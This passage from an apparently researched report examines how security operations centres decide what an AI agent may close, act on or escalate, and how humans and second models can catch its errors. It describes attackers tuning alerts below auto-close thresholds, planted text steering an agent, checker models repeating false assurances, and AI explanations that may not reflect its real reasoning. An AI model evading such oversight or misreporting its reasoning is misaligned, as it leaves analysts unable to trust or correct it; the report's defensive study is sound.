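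Chowdhury and Tanvir add a safety rule that escalates any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, because the model's prediction is uncertain. The rule has no effect, because with a threshold of 9% those alerts already go to an analyst.

### Three zones instead of two

Software in a SOC can close an alert, act on it, or pass it to a person, so a single cut-off isn't enough to separate the options. Doctors similarly choose between withholding treatment, ordering a test, and treating without testing. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out when each of these is best.

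In a SOC, the human reviewer takes the place of the medical test. A review costs something, and its result is sometimes wrong. The security version below, including every number in it, is an original illustration and not a published result. It uses these quantities:

- p is the probability that the alert is malicious.
- C_FN is the cost of leaving a real attack alone.
- C_FP is the cost of acting against something harmless, such as isolating a healthy server.
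- h is the cost of one human review.
- m is the reviewer's miss rate, the share of real attacks the reviewer closes.
- f is the reviewer's false-action rate, the share of harmless cases in which the reviewer takes action.

C_FP is different here from the cost in Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation, where a false positive mainly wasted an analyst's time. That cost is now h. Assuming that the right action stops an attack and has no further cost, the average costs are:

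- **Close automatically:** p·C_FN
- **Act automatically:** (1 − p)·C_FP
- **Send to a person:** h + p·m·C_FN + (1 − p)·f·C_FP

The first boundary is where closing stops being cheaper than review. Closing is cheaper when

p·C_FN < h + p·m·C_FN + (1 − p)·f·C_FP

Moving every term that contains p to the left gives

p·[(1 − m)·C_FN + f·C_FP] < h + f·C_FP

so software should close the alert automatically when

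p < (h + f·C_FP) ÷ ((1 − m)·C_FN + f·C_FP)

The second boundary is where acting becomes cheaper than review:

(1 − p)·C_FP < h + p·m·C_FN + (1 − p)·f·C_FP

Subtracting the last term from both sides leaves

(1 − p)·(1 − f)·C_FP < h + p·m·C_FN

and collecting the terms in p shows that software should act automatically when

p > ((1 − f)·C_FP − h) ÷ ((1 − f)·C_FP + m·C_FN)

A person should review alerts that fall between the two boundaries. The medical thresholds in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* have the same form, but use the accuracy of a diagnostic test instead of the accuracy of the reviewer.

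Suppose a missed attack costs 10,000, a review costs 10 and isolating a healthy laptop costs 500, in any currency. Suppose also that the reviewer acts wrongly in 5% of harmless cases and misses 17% of attacks, the same rate as analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial who worked without the agent's verdict.

If an alert about the laptop has a 5% chance of being real, closing it costs 500 on average and isolating the laptop costs 475. Sending it to a person costs about 119 (10 for the review, 85 for attacks the reviewer misses and 24 for laptops the reviewer isolates by mistake), so the review is worthwhile. If the chance is 0.1%, closing the alert costs 10 on average, the same as the review alone, so software should close it.

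The table gives the range of probabilities in which a person should decide. The second column of results uses a miss rate of 46%, the rate in Microsoft's trial when analysts saw the agent wrongly clear a threat.

| Action | Reviewer misses 17% | Reviewer misses 46% |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop (a mistake costs 500) | 0.4% to 21% | 0.6% to 9% |
| Isolate a production server (a mistake costs 50,000) | 23% to 97% | 32% to 91% |

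Less reliable reviewers should get fewer alerts, with some of the others closed automatically and the rest acted on automatically. If reviewers miss nearly half of the attacks, sending them an alert is not much better than closing it. When an attack is fairly likely, isolating the laptop at once is safer than risking a reviewer's mistake. So a SOC that lets its analysts become over-reliant on an agent also weakens the case for keeping those analysts.

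The 46% miss rate fits the lower boundary better than the upper one because it comes from emails the agent had cleared. When the agent correctly flagged an email, analysts missed only 12% of threats. Using 12% for the upper boundary would raise that boundary from 21% to 28% for the laptop. The 5% false-action rate is also lower than any in the trial, where analysts without the agent's verdict wrongly flagged 35% of harmless emails. At that rate, and with 17% of attacks missed, people should review laptop alerts only between 2% and 16%.

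The server's lower boundary looks alarming because few security managers would let software close an alert with a 20% chance of being a real attack on a production server. The result has two causes, and both could change.

First, the example assumes that a missed attack costs 10,000 on either machine. If a missed attack on the server costs 1,000,000, people should review alerts from 0.3% to 22%, almost the same range as for the laptop. The relative size of the two mistakes matters most.

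Second, the reviewer in the example wrongly isolates the server in 5% of harmless cases, and each mistake costs 2,500 on average. A more careful reviewer might check with the server's owner first and be wrong only 0.5% of the time. If a missed attack still cost 10,000, the lower boundary would fall from 23% to 3%. Better reviewers therefore justify more human review, particularly for actions that could do serious damage.

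With the original figures, a laptop alert is also not worth reviewing if each review costs more than about 370, because closing the alert or isolating the laptop will always be cheaper. A busy queue raises the cost of a review, because when every analyst is occupied, reviewing one alert makes another wait.

The decision also depends on how soon someone can review the alert. If it arrives at 3 a.m. and nobody will read it until nine, a correct verdict may come too late to stop the attack. In the calculation, this delay is equivalent to a miss rate close to 100%, so review has no value and each machine again has a single threshold for isolation. Software should then isolate the laptop if an attack is more than about 5% likely, and the server if it is more than 83% likely. A SOC may therefore reasonably give software more freedom at night.

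### Where the calculation fails

The calculation depends on p being well calibrated, so that about one in ten alerts scored at 10% is really an attack. A model can lose calibration when it is moved to another network. Suppose it was trained on data in which half of all alerts were attacks. If it scores a new alert at 50%, the alert's details favour neither an attack nor a false alarm. In a queue where only 2% of alerts are real, the right estimate for that alert is therefore 2%. Software using the uncorrected score would isolate the laptop, when the decision should have gone to a person.

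A SOC can correct for the different base rate if it knows that rate. New kinds of attack are harder to correct for, because there are no past cases to check the score against. An intruder who uses the company's own administration tools may look like an engineer at work, and the model may put the probability of an attack at 0.1% when it is really 5%, so that software closes the alert.

SOCs have little research to help them judge how large this problem is. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found that only a small subset included evidence from working SOCs. They list performance in unfamiliar environments and resistance to deliberate evasion among the persistent gaps.

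The medical comparison doesn't cover deliberate evasion, because an attacker can adapt to a threshold on purpose and a disease can't. An attacker can buy the same security product and try variations of an attack until its alerts score below 0.4%. Software will then close every alert from that attack, however accurate the human reviewers are. The average error rate on past alerts therefore doesn't predict how often the software will miss an attacker who is looking for its errors. Sending a random share of low-scoring alerts to analysts makes the tactic riskier, because the attacker can't know which ones analysts will read.

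The costs are also largely guesswork. Ndichu and colleagues cite IBM's 2024 estimate that the average data breach costs $4.88 million, but most missed alerts do not lead to a breach. The illustration's figure of 10,000 for a missed attack, taken as dollars, would be right if about one missed attack in 490 caused an average breach. If one in 49 did, a missed attack would cost about $100,000, and people should review laptop alerts from 0.04% to 2.7%. There could be a very large number of alerts between 0.04% and 0.4%, so the estimated cost of a missed attack could determine how many analysts the SOC needs.

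The formula also treats each alert separately, even when several come from the same intrusion. Reviewers' accuracy varies too. In Griffiths's experiment, when people's workload or fatigue was higher than usual for them, they were less likely to resolve a conflict the software had missed. Reviewers will probably do worst near the lower boundary, where real attacks are rarest.

A SOC can still use the calculation by trying a low and a high estimate for each cost. Whether a missed attack costs 10,000 or 100,000, software should isolate a laptop when the probability of an attack is 50%, and a person should review an alert when it is 1%. At 0.1%, the lower estimate favours closing the alert and the higher one favours a review, so the SOC should keep people involved until it has a better estimate.

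### Rules for when the estimates are wrong

Because the estimates will sometimes be badly wrong, a SOC also needs rules that limit the damage. The most useful rule is to prefer actions that people can quickly reverse. If staff can reconnect a wrongly isolated server within minutes, and the mistake therefore costs 500 instead of 50,000, the threshold for letting software act alone falls from 97% to 21%. The appropriate amount of autonomy can therefore vary widely with what the playbook does, even for the same server and model.

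The evidence for preferring reversible actions comes from accidents such as Defender's deleted shortcuts and CrowdStrike's crashed machines, which took days to repair. In the port exercises, by contrast, analysts simply reversed CyberAlly's unintended blocks. Nobody has compared similar SOCs with and without reversible playbooks. Reversal also works only if somebody notices the mistake, so the software needs to notify the people affected of what it did and whom to call. Even then, some harm can't be undone, since reopening a wrongly closed alert is easy but doesn't recover stolen data.

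Another rule is to limit how many machines or accounts software can affect before a person has to approve more. The cost formula would treat 1,000 wrongly isolated laptops as 1,000 separate mistakes at 500 each, or 500,000 in total. But losing them all at once could stop the company from working, which would cost far more. If software has to stop for approval after ten laptops, a faulty rule would cost about 5,000 before someone saw it.

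The CrowdStrike outage is the best evidence for such a limit, but the limit can also slow the response to a real attack. If malware is spreading through 200 laptops, the automated response will reach the limit, and the malware can keep spreading until someone approves further action. A SOC can reduce that delay by making sure that someone is always available to give approval, and by setting a higher limit for actions that are easy to reverse.

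Some actions should be technically impossible for the software, whatever probability it calculates. An agent whose account has no permission to disable backups can't do so by mistake or because of planted text. Withholding permission protects against an attacker who deliberately produces a high score, which is the case the cost formula handles worst. The evidence again comes from incidents, such as the PocketOS deletion, and from long-standing security practice, not from trials.

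A SOC can combine this with the approval rule from Mohsin's level 2. The response agent's account could isolate ordinary laptops by itself but would need a second credential, held only by an analyst, to isolate a critical server. Mohsin and colleagues also suggest switches for shutting agents down, records of everything the agents do, and fallback procedures for working without them. A hard limit will occasionally block the right action, so the SOC should set one only for actions whose worst outcome it could not accept.

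Finally, a SOC can give a system more autonomy in steps. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that a new malware detector should only watch until its accuracy is clear, then begin to act. CyberAlly progressed similarly, from having analysts check every verdict to taking supervised action on low-risk cases. But those steps followed the analysts' growing trust. People can come to trust a system simply because they are used to it, so a count of checked decisions is a better basis for the next step.

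The SOC can use the cost calculation to estimate roughly how long that count needs to be. In the illustration, software should close laptop alerts only if fewer than 0.42% of them are attacks. If analysts check about 710 of the alerts the software would close and find no attacks, the SOC can be 95% confident that the true share is below that limit, because if the share were 0.42%, a sample of that size would contain no attacks only about 5% of the time. This assumes that the analysts find every attack in the sample. If they miss 46% of attacks, they need to check about 1,300 alerts.

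For the production server, software should act alone only if it is correct at least 96.5% of the time or so. Showing this with the same confidence would take about 84 correct decisions in a row. Few companies see that many attacks on their production servers in a year, so most would need to keep a person approving server isolation for a long time. They could automate laptop isolation much sooner, because the software needs to be correct only a little over a fifth of the time for laptops.

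These counts apply only to the system and the kinds of alert that analysts tested. A new model, a change in the detection rules or a merger with another company's network can make the old record irrelevant. The SOC should then reduce the software's autonomy until analysts have checked enough new decisions, even if the previous version never made a mistake.

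## How can people stay able to catch errors?

Every safeguard that relies on human review assumes the reviewer would notice a mistake. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts noticed only about half of the threats the agent had wrongly cleared. A SOC can try to raise that share by changing what analysts see, when they see it and how they practise, or by having a second model check the first. Having people decide before they see the machine's verdict is among the better-tested remedies, but it solves only part of the problem. Planting mistakes for analysts to catch doesn't solve the problem by itself, but it is the most practical way to test whether the other measures work.

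### Explanations

An agent that clears the São Paulo login will usually give a reason, such as "the user was connected through the company VPN". In principle, an analyst who can see the reason can spot a bad one. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of presenting an AI's reasons. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each format:

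- a bar showing how confident the AI was
- two or three sentences of prose, leading from an observation to a conclusion
- a counterfactual, which states what would have changed the verdict (for example, the alert would matter less if the address weren't on a list of known threats)
- a hybrid, which showed the confidence bar and gave the reasoning on request

| Average result | Confidence bar | Prose | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
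|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 seconds | 16.7 seconds | 21.2 seconds | 19.1 seconds |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust in the AI (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The hybrid's lead over the counterfactual could be chance. Nobody judged alerts without an explanation, so the study can't show that any format is better than no explanation. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, also doesn't report separate results for alerts where the AI was wrong. A format could therefore have raised accuracy just by persuading people to follow an AI that was usually right. Trust scores rose along with accuracy, which is consistent with that. The paper calls these scores "trust calibration", but the scale measures how much people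 say they trust the AI.

Novices read the prose explanations quickly and sometimes accepted them uncritically. Rajhans still recommends prose as the main explanation for junior analysts, with counterfactuals as the next step. A SOC worried about over-reliance might prefer the opposite order.

A more basic objection is that a plausible explanation can be wrong. A language model might attribute an accountant's strange login to a VPN, which sounds sensible even if the VPN was off that day. The model's stated reasoning also may not be what produced its verdict. An analyst who finds the explanation convincing still hasn't checked whether it is true.

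Research outside security suggests that explanations help when they make this check easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a finding that explanations raised trust in right and wrong suggestions alike, while clickable sources helped people reject the wrong ones. For the São Paulo login, the most useful explanation may be a link to the VPN log at 9:40, where the analyst can see within seconds whether there was a connection. The screenshots that won over analysts in the university SOC served a similar purpose. Links take some engineering, and they lead only to evidence the agent collected.

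### Saying how often the machine is wrong

Tilbury and Flowerday's review, *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, recommends that a tool show analysts its accuracy over time and, for each recommendation, its confidence, its justification and the options it rejected. Analysts need to know both accuracy and confidence because an agent that is right about 95% of the logins it clears may still have low confidence in a particular one.

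In *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) then proposed four success factors for adopting automation: automating by task, automating by process, appraising the automation's performance, and training analysts in how the systems work. Both lists are recommendations drawn from earlier research, and neither shows that analysts who receive this information or training catch more mistakes. But appraisal has to come before disclosure, since a SOC can't disclose an error rate that nobody has measured.

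The wording of the disclosure may matter. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had 175 students classify pictures of invented tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. They told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told another that it was right 80% of the time, and gave a third no figure. Students told the error rate were less likely than those told the accuracy rate to follow bad advice, and less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes later, when they worked alone.

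Analysts in Microsoft's trial were told that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct. A SOC could easily say instead that one in 20 emails the agent clears is a threat, but the change may not help much. An earlier study that Vicente and Matute cite found no difference between the two wordings, and in another of their own experiments, people who had been warned still made more errors than people working without AI. Evidence on showing the AI's uncertainty about a particular case is also mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a survey, lists it among the measures with no effect, while *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites a study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" helped, depending on the wording.

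### Deciding first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. The system might show its answer only after the user has recorded their own, or only after a delay.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested several such designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave good advice on 75% of the meals.

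| Correct ingredient chosen | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people with forcing did slightly worse when the AI was right (roughly 67% against 72%). *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that forcing in this study reduced people's reliance on correct advice as well as wrong advice. A SOC might accept that trade-off if missing an intruder does much more harm than investigating a harmless login.

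People also found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefits went mostly to people who enjoy demanding mental work. A manager who lets analysts choose the interface they like most may therefore remove the one that best helps them catch the AI's errors.

Choosing ingredients for a small payment is very different from professional work, but two medical studies tested experts. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results immediately, and eight had to record their own findings first. When the AI flagged a finding, 71% of the first group's answers agreed with it, compared with 65% of the second group's. Deciding first made people less likely to agree with the AI,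 whether it was right or wrong, and made no clear difference to overall accuracy.

The radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. For a SOC, the findings that the AI had not flagged matter more. The radiologists marked 7% of these as present when they saw the AI's results immediately and 8% when they decided first, a difference that could be due to chance. The study therefore offers little evidence that deciding first would help analysts catch the threats an agent misses.

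*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who consulted the AI from the start scored 85% and those who gave their own answers first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The group that started with the AI did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well on average as either group, so the doctors had little to gain from forming their own opinions first. Deciding first is more useful when people have information the AI lacks, as in-house analysts often do.

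The extra time was modest in both studies. The average time per X-ray was almost the same in Fogliato's two groups. Everett's doctors took 688 seconds per case if they decided first and 631 if they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and made it statistically significant.

Analysts could lose far more time than the doctors, who had all the evidence in front of them from the start. An analyst who had to gather evidence independently could spend 75 minutes on an alert, which would cancel out the benefit of having an agent. It would take less time to show analysts the evidence the agent collected but hide its verdict until they had recorded their own. This might suit disruptive decisions, such as isolating a server, and a sample of other decisions.

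Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on 373 people assessing the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. The type of question may matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested 214 people reviewing an AI's plans for writing tasks. Questions about a plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental effort. Participants thought "what if" questions helped more. Combining the two kinds may have been worse than asking about assumptions alone. Before closing the São Paulo alert, an analyst might similarly have to answer "What must be true for this login to be harmless?"

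### Auditing closed alerts

None of this helps with alerts that no analyst sees. Under a resolve-benign protocol, somebody has to reopen a random sample of what the agent closed. As with the 710 laptop alerts, the number of checks depends on how rare the threats are. If a share p of the closed items are threats, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the SOC needs

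(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

which is about 3 ÷ p when p is small. In the earlier phishing example, 2.7% of the emails that the agent passed as harmless were threats. The table gives the number of checks for that share and for two lower ones, with the hours they would take at Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts an hour.

| Threats among closed items | Random checks needed | Analyst time |
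|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | About 110 | 9 hours |
| One in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 250 hours |
| One in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 2,500 hours |

A better agent is harder to check this way. If one in 10,000 of the alerts checked is a threat, an analyst would need more than a year of full-time work for a good chance of finding a threat. An auditor who misses 17% of threats needs about a fifth more checks for the same chance.

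Finding a threat also leaves the error rate uncertain. If 110 checks turn up one threat, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 4,300 and one in 20. The discovery is still useful because the SOC can search for other alerts that the agent closed for the same mistaken reason.

A SOC can use its review time better by checking some types of closed alert more often, such as those involving important servers or those the agent closed after its searches found nothing. It should still choose some closed alerts at random, since a targeted audit finds only the kinds of mistake that somebody expected.

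Aaron Bugal of Sophos told PCQuest that the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing an autonomous system's decisions. Sophos is a vendor, but it has relevant experience because it closes more than half of its cases autonomously. A SOC that stopped auditing after six months would miss any problems introduced by a later model update. Bugal also recommends testing whether applications keep recording events under heavy load or attack, because neither an agent nor an auditor can investigate unlogged activity.

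### Planting known mistakes

Attacks are rare, so a SOC can plant its own rather than wait for one to turn up in an audit. One method is to stage an attack, such as a sign-in from São Paulo to a test account, and see whether anyone responds. *SAIBERSOC* used recorded attacks in this way. A staged attack tests the detection rules, the agent and the analysts together, so any of them could have caused a miss.

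The other method tests only the reviewer. The SOC takes a real attack from its records, attaches a convincing but false report that it was harmless, and puts it in the review queue. Bono did much the same in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Any SOC whose agent is nearly always right needs such a test, because analysts who approve everything will get nearly the same results as those who check carefully.

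*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues did this in medicine. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
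| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups looked equally good when the AI's advice was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the newest to catch the mistake. A hospital that checked only cases where the AI was right would have missed this difference.

Planting false verdicts measures how often analysts catch errors with far fewer cases than a random audit needs. Suppose a SOC plants 100 false "harmless" verdicts over a year, about two a week, and its analysts catch 54. The team's true catch rate for cases like these is probably between 44% and 64%, well below the 83% that analysts in Microsoft's trial achieved without seeing the agent's verdict. A hundred cases are enough to judge the team but too few to rank individual analysts.

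Someone has to build realistic test cases and keep a list of them, so that no playbook locks a real account and no real evidence gets lost among the fakes. Analysts may learn to recognise the fakes. Planting threats also makes threats more common in the queue, and because people miss rare things more often, the team will probably do better on the test than it normally does. But seeing threats more often may keep analysts watchful, which is partly why airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Telling analysts afterwards which cases they missed would give them feedback they seldom get from real alerts.

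Planted cases can only imitate attacks that somebody has thought of. Random audits are slow, but they can turn up the others.

### A second model as checker

A second model could review every closed alert, which few human teams have the capacity to do. But if the first model wrongly labels an alert harmless, that label could mislead the second model as easily as it misleads people.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested this with software code. They used 916 pairs of functions (small sections of a program), each with a version containing a security flaw and a repaired version. Eleven model configurations from four vendors judged whether functions were vulnerable, in 16,572 audits. Most audits came with notes from an analysis tool, some of which the researchers had falsified. A false assurance claimed that a missing safety check was present, and a false alarm claimed that an existing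 check was missing. A model could refute either by reading the code.

The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. In a follow-up test, four of the seven models lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy, and they helped deepseek-chat, which correctly cleared 79% of repaired functions with false alarms and 67% with true notes.

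The models' written answers suggest why. A model usually responded to an alarm by going to the line in question and finding the check, but it tended to repeat an assurance without verifying it. Deepseek-chat disputed the notes in at least 80% of its answers when they contained false alarms, but in only about 28% when they contained false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually tell that an assurance was false, but often didn't verify it unless asked. Analysts in Microsoft's trial showed much the same pattern.

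Telling the model to be sceptical was unreliable. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on a new set, and that smaller gain could be chance. It worked better to check each claim against the code in a separate request, then give the model a list of the contradicted claims before it made its judgement. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could also be chance.

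A person's answers can also bias a model's. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the instruction evidently didn't work. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% of the time when it hadn't.

A SOC should therefore give the checking model the alert and the logs but withhold the first agent's verdict. If the checker has to review the agent's report, a separate step should test each claim in it, for example by searching the VPN log for a connection at 9:40. The models Liu and Gao tested judged isolated pieces of code. Most ran with extended reasoning switched off, and none came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The effect could be much larger or smaller for a leading model investigating alerts.

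Even a checker that never sees the first model's verdict may make the same mistakes. The agent in the phishing example missed 24 threats. A checker that catches 80% of threats would recover about 19 of them if its mistakes were unrelated to the agent's, but only six if it made the same mistake on three-quarters of them. A SOC can use planted verdicts to find out which case its checker is closer to, and it can test a model on thousands of them without the model getting tired or learning to expect them.

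### Practice without the tools

Analysts also need to practise investigating by hand, because hiding verdicts and planting mistakes won't help those who no longer know how to investigate. Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that wasn't possible. Investigating two alerts a week by hand, at 75 minutes each, would take each SOC analyst about 6% of a 40-hour week.

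The same hours can also serve as an audit if analysts review alerts the agent has closed, without seeing its verdict. Nearly all of these alerts will be harmless, so the SOC should add some alerts from past attacks, or analysts will mostly practise closing alerts.

Drills with the agent switched off test the whole team. They could show that nobody on the night shift can write a SIEM search any more, or that only the agent's account has access to the VPN logs. A SOC can run the drills on a cyber range to avoid leaving the real network less protected, but it still has to find cover for the people taking part. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether experienced people lose skill at all, so they can't be used to decide how often a team should drill.

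Rotation moves people between triage, writing detection rules and hunting for intruders. Someone who has written the travel rule will know when it fails, and someone who has hunted through mailboxes will know where an intruder might hide a forwarding rule. The drawback is that people spend part of each year on work they have less experience with.

Arguments for manual shifts and rotation in SOCs rely on Bainbridge's reasoning and professional opinion. The medical trials described above tested when doctors should see the AI's answer, not how much practice they need without it.

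Training in how the tools work is easier to arrange, but it did not prevent automation bias in the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. Letting people see the machine make mistakes may be more effective. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI make mistakes early on were less inclined to follow its later advice, although a bad first impression can also make people reject good advice. A SOC could plant some mistakes among plenty of correct answers from the agent during a new analyst's first few weeks.

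Managers also need to measure skill separately from job satisfaction, which did not indicate learning in Swimlane's survey. It would be more informative to track the share of attacks analysts catch without the agent and the share they catch when the agent has wrongly labeled an attack harmless. If both shares fall, analysts probably need more practice. If only the second falls, analysts can still investigate but have stopped checking the agent's verdicts, and the SOC should hide those verdicts more often.
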